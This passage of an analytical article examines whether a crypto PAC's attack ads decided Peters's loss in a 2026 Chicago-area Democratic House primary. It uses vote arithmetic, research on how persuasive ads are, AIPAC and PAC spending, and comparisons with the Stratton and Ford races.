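Miller beat Peters by 27.9 percentage points. Each voter who switched from her to him would have narrowed the gap by two votes, so about 14 percent of everyone who voted would have had to switch for the two to tie. Even then, Jackson would have won with 28.9 percent, and Miller and Peters would each have had 26.4 percent.

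| Outcome | Voters who would have had to switch | Share of all voters | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters passes Jackson | 6,916 from Jackson to Peters | 8.2% | Miller |
| Miller falls behind Jackson | 9,714 from Miller to Peters | 11.5% | Jackson |
| Peters ties Miller | 11,772 from Miller to Peters | 14.0% | Jackson |
| Peters finishes first | 11,086 from Miller and 1,373 from Jackson | 14.8% | Peters |

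To win, Peters would have needed at least 12,459 of Miller's and Jackson's voters to switch to him, which is more people than voted for him. If he had gained only people who stayed home, he would have needed 23,545 of them.

If the ads cut Peters's vote in half and every voter he lost went to Miller, then without the ads Peters would have had 20,980 votes, Miller 23,544 and Jackson 24,321. The ads would then have decided the election by taking the nomination from Jackson. Peters would have lost even without them.

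Some ballots were also cast too early for Fairshake to influence. Early voting began on 5 February, according to Ballotpedia, about ten days before the first mailing could have gone out and three weeks before Fairshake reported buying airtime.

### What research on political ads suggests

Political scientists have found that ads usually change few votes in general elections. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on mail, phone calls, home visits and advertising. Such experiments compare randomly chosen voters whom a campaign contacted with voters it left alone. The average effect on whom people voted for was about zero. Most voters in a general election already know which party they prefer.

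A primary is different because all the candidates belong to the same party, and Kalla and Broockman found signs of persuasion in primaries and in votes on ballot measures. In *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (2022), John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw compared places that saw different amounts of advertising between 2000 and 2018, including neighboring counties in different television markets. They found a similar pattern across offices, with ads having much larger effects in races for lower offices than in presidential races. Their study covered general elections, but the same reasoning applies to Peters's race, since voters know less about candidates for lower offices.

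During the 2006 campaign for governor of Texas, Alan Gerber and colleagues ran an experiment to measure the effect of television ads. They randomly assigned when and how heavily Governor Rick Perry's ads would run in different markets, and polled about 1,000 registered voters a day. They reported in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011) that the heaviest advertising raised Perry's support by about five points, but most of the gain disappeared within a week or so.

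In a 2020 study, Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck tested 49 ads from the 2016 presidential race on 34,000 people and found much smaller effects. The average ad changed vote choice by less than one percentage point, and attacks worked about as well as positive ads. But nearly everyone already had an opinion of Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, while few voters had one of Peters.

None of these studies covers an attack on a little-known candidate in a ten-way primary, so they are only a rough guide. The Texas result suggests that Fairshake could have lowered Peters's share by several points, especially if its ads stayed on the air until the vote. If he had taken five more points from Miller, he would still have finished third, with about 17 percent. Taking ten would also have left him third, with about 22 percent to Jackson's 29 and Miller's 30.

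Fairshake's budget was large for the number of people who voted, at about $9.70 a ballot, but some of it may have been wasted. If the group bought time on Chicago's broadcast stations, for example, most viewers would have lived outside the district.

### Miller's support and AIPAC's target

Miller's rise accounts for most of the gap. She had 9 percent in the December poll and 40 percent in March, while Peters was not close to the lead in either public poll. In December, just over a quarter of voters knew her, with 24 percent viewing her favorably and 3 percent unfavorably. Her pollster wrote that she had a clear path to victory "with the right resources to introduce her to the district's voters".

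Affordable Chicago Now! then spent $4.4 million promoting her, which provided much of what the pollster had asked for. Her own campaign had spent another $1.5 million by 25 February, compared with his $942,000.

Miller's support grew by about 31 points in the months when her side was spending heavily to make her known, much more than the attack on Peters could plausibly explain. This timing does not prove that the ads for Miller won the race, because she already represented more than a quarter of the district on the county board and many local officials endorsed her.

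The People's Lobby, an ally of Peters that once employed him, blamed his defeat on corporate and AIPAC money in *A Mixed Night for Progressives*. It wrote that his opponents had received $5.7 million from "AIPAC and crypto super PACs", but about $1.4 million of that was AI industry money for Jackson. The group's members knocked on tens of thousands of doors in the race, and it raised money for online messages that it said reached hundreds of thousands of voters.

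Accounts differ on whom AIPAC was trying to stop. The New Republic wrote that the "unstated goal" of the spending for Miller was to defeat Peters, who is Jewish and had criticized Israel's prime minister and called for a ceasefire in Gaza. The American Prospect described the race as a contest between AIPAC's money and the AI money behind Jackson, which would make Jackson the main obstacle.

The polls support the second interpretation, because they had Jackson leading and Peters in single digits. But AIPAC had reason to want both men to lose. Heartland Signal reported that Jackson, in his answers to a WBEZ survey, supported conditions on aid to Israel, said he believed Israel had committed genocide in Gaza and denounced AIPAC's support. Unlike Peters, he did not oppose the aid itself. The ads only praised Miller, so the spending reports cannot show which man worried AIPAC more.

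### Jackson's name and the crowded field

Jackson beat Peters by more than 16 points after raising about a quarter as much money. More than eight in ten voters knew Jackson in December, with 44 percent viewing him favorably and 42 percent unfavorably. "He's a name," Peters complained that month, arguing that the election "cannot be about your name". Rich Miller quoted Peters in *Attempted Jesse Jackson Jr. comeback runs into some reality* (2025) and replied that the name was "still golden in the Chicago area".

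Outside money also helped Jackson, but its net effect may have been small because rival AI-funded groups spent on both sides. His vote share was only about five points higher than in the December poll, when 44 percent of voters were undecided.

The candidates who finished below Peters received 15,452 votes in total. If he had won all of those votes, he would have passed Jackson but still finished about 8,100 votes behind Miller. Without those candidates in the race, he could have won only if Miller had also received fewer votes.

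Peters suggested ranked-choice voting to WILL, but the same problem limits what it could have done for him. Under that system, voters rank the candidates, and officials eliminate the last-place candidate and transfer those ballots to the voters' next choices until someone has a majority. Peters would have needed enough transfers to pass Jackson, and then a large majority of Jackson's voters to prefer him to Miller. No public poll measured the district's voters' second choices.

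### The money from David Hogg's PAC

People close to the Peters campaign also blame Leaders We Deserve, a PAC that supported him. David Hogg, a gun-control activist and former vice chair of the Democratic National Committee, founded it to elect young progressives. The PAC endorsed Peters in May 2025 and said he would be a top priority, according to unnamed sources in Axios' *David Hogg's PAC leaves some Dem campaigns fuming*. The sources said the PAC promised the campaign a "sizable investment" and told one of its allies that it would spend $1 million and announce the spending publicly.

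Both sides agree that in October the PAC told the campaign it would not invest in the race. The sources also said the PAC had urged Peters to moderate his image by writing a position paper for AIPAC and turning down an endorsement from Justice Democrats, a left-wing group that supports primary challengers.

Matilda Bress, a spokesperson for Leaders We Deserve, said the PAC had worked closely with Peters but its polling found "absolutely no path to victory for him". She said his 28-point loss confirmed the decision, and that small donors expected the PAC not to "light millions on fire". In the statement Axios quoted, she did not address the alleged $1 million promise. She also said the PAC was proud to be Justice Democrats' partner.

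The PAC had faced a similar complaint before. Axios cited a Washington Post report that it had backed out of spending $400,000 on Irene Shin, a candidate in a Virginia special election. Other candidates praised the PAC. Nida Allam, who narrowly lost a House primary in North Carolina, said its $400,000 in ads had kept her competitive.

Bress's argument from the result is weaker than her argument from the polls. Peters lost by 28 points without the $1 million, so the margin cannot show how he would have done with it. The money would have more than tripled what outside groups spent to support him. If it had arrived in the fall, he could have introduced himself to voters before Fairshake attacked him. Even with the money, his side would have had only about a third of what Affordable Chicago Now! spent on Miller.

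Peters's largest prospective backer withdrew about four months before Fairshake's first mailing, so Fairshake's attack could not have caused the withdrawal. The backer, also a PAC, said it withdrew because Peters was already too far behind.

### Stratton and Ford

Fairshake spent much more attacking two other Illinois Democrats, and both won. It spent more than $10 million against Juliana Stratton, who won the Senate primary with 40.4 percent to Raja Krishnamoorthi's 32.7, and nearly $2.5 million against La Shawn Ford in the 7th District.

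Stratton gained support late in the race. In early February she trailed Krishnamoorthi by 34 percent to 23. *Stratton Gaining on Krishnamoorthi is Democratic Primary for U.S. Senate* (Williams, 2026), published on 25 February, reported a later poll in which she trailed by only 29 to 27. Williams works for Public Policy Polling, and the Democratic Lieutenant Governors Association, which supported Stratton, posted his memo. She won by nearly eight points, a better result than even this poll had shown.

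But Stratton had advantages that Peters lacked. Governor JB Pritzker endorsed her within a day of her entering the race and campaigned with her at the end, according to DL News' *Crypto loses Illinois Senate vote but Fairshake Super PAC vows to fight*, in addition to helping fund a super PAC for her. In December, 42 percent of voters knew her and 20 percent supported her, four times the share who supported Peters in his race.

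About 1.26 million people voted in the Democratic Senate primary, so the $10 million Fairshake spent against Stratton came to roughly $8 a ballot, slightly less than it spent per ballot against Peters.

Ford is the closer comparison. Like Peters, he was a state legislator who had voted for SB 1797 and was running for an open Chicago-area House seat against a candidate with AIPAC's support. House districts have nearly equal populations, so Fairshake spent about three times as much per resident against Ford as against Peters. Brown reported that at least four other groups also spent money against Ford or for his opponents.

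Ford's victory shows that a candidate could survive this combination of attack ads and well-funded rivals, but the ads may still have reduced his margin. Fairshake also had a reason to spend more against candidates who looked likely to win, so its largest campaigns may have targeted the candidates who were hardest to beat. That would make its ads look less effective than they were in a simple comparison of spending and results.

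By White's count, the crypto groups put 90 percent of their Illinois spending into two races they lost, which Stratton and Ford won. Apart from Peters's defeat, their only successes were the victories of Bean, who was already leading the polls, and Budzinski, a sitting member of Congress.

Fairshake claimed success anyway. "Illinois voters have elected more pro-crypto members of Congress," spokesperson Geoff Vetter said after the primary. DL News listed Miller among the "Fairshake-backed" winners, although the group had bought no ads for her. Opposing Peters may have helped Fairshake even if he would have lost without the ads, because the group could count his race as a victory and warn other legislators about voting for crypto rules.
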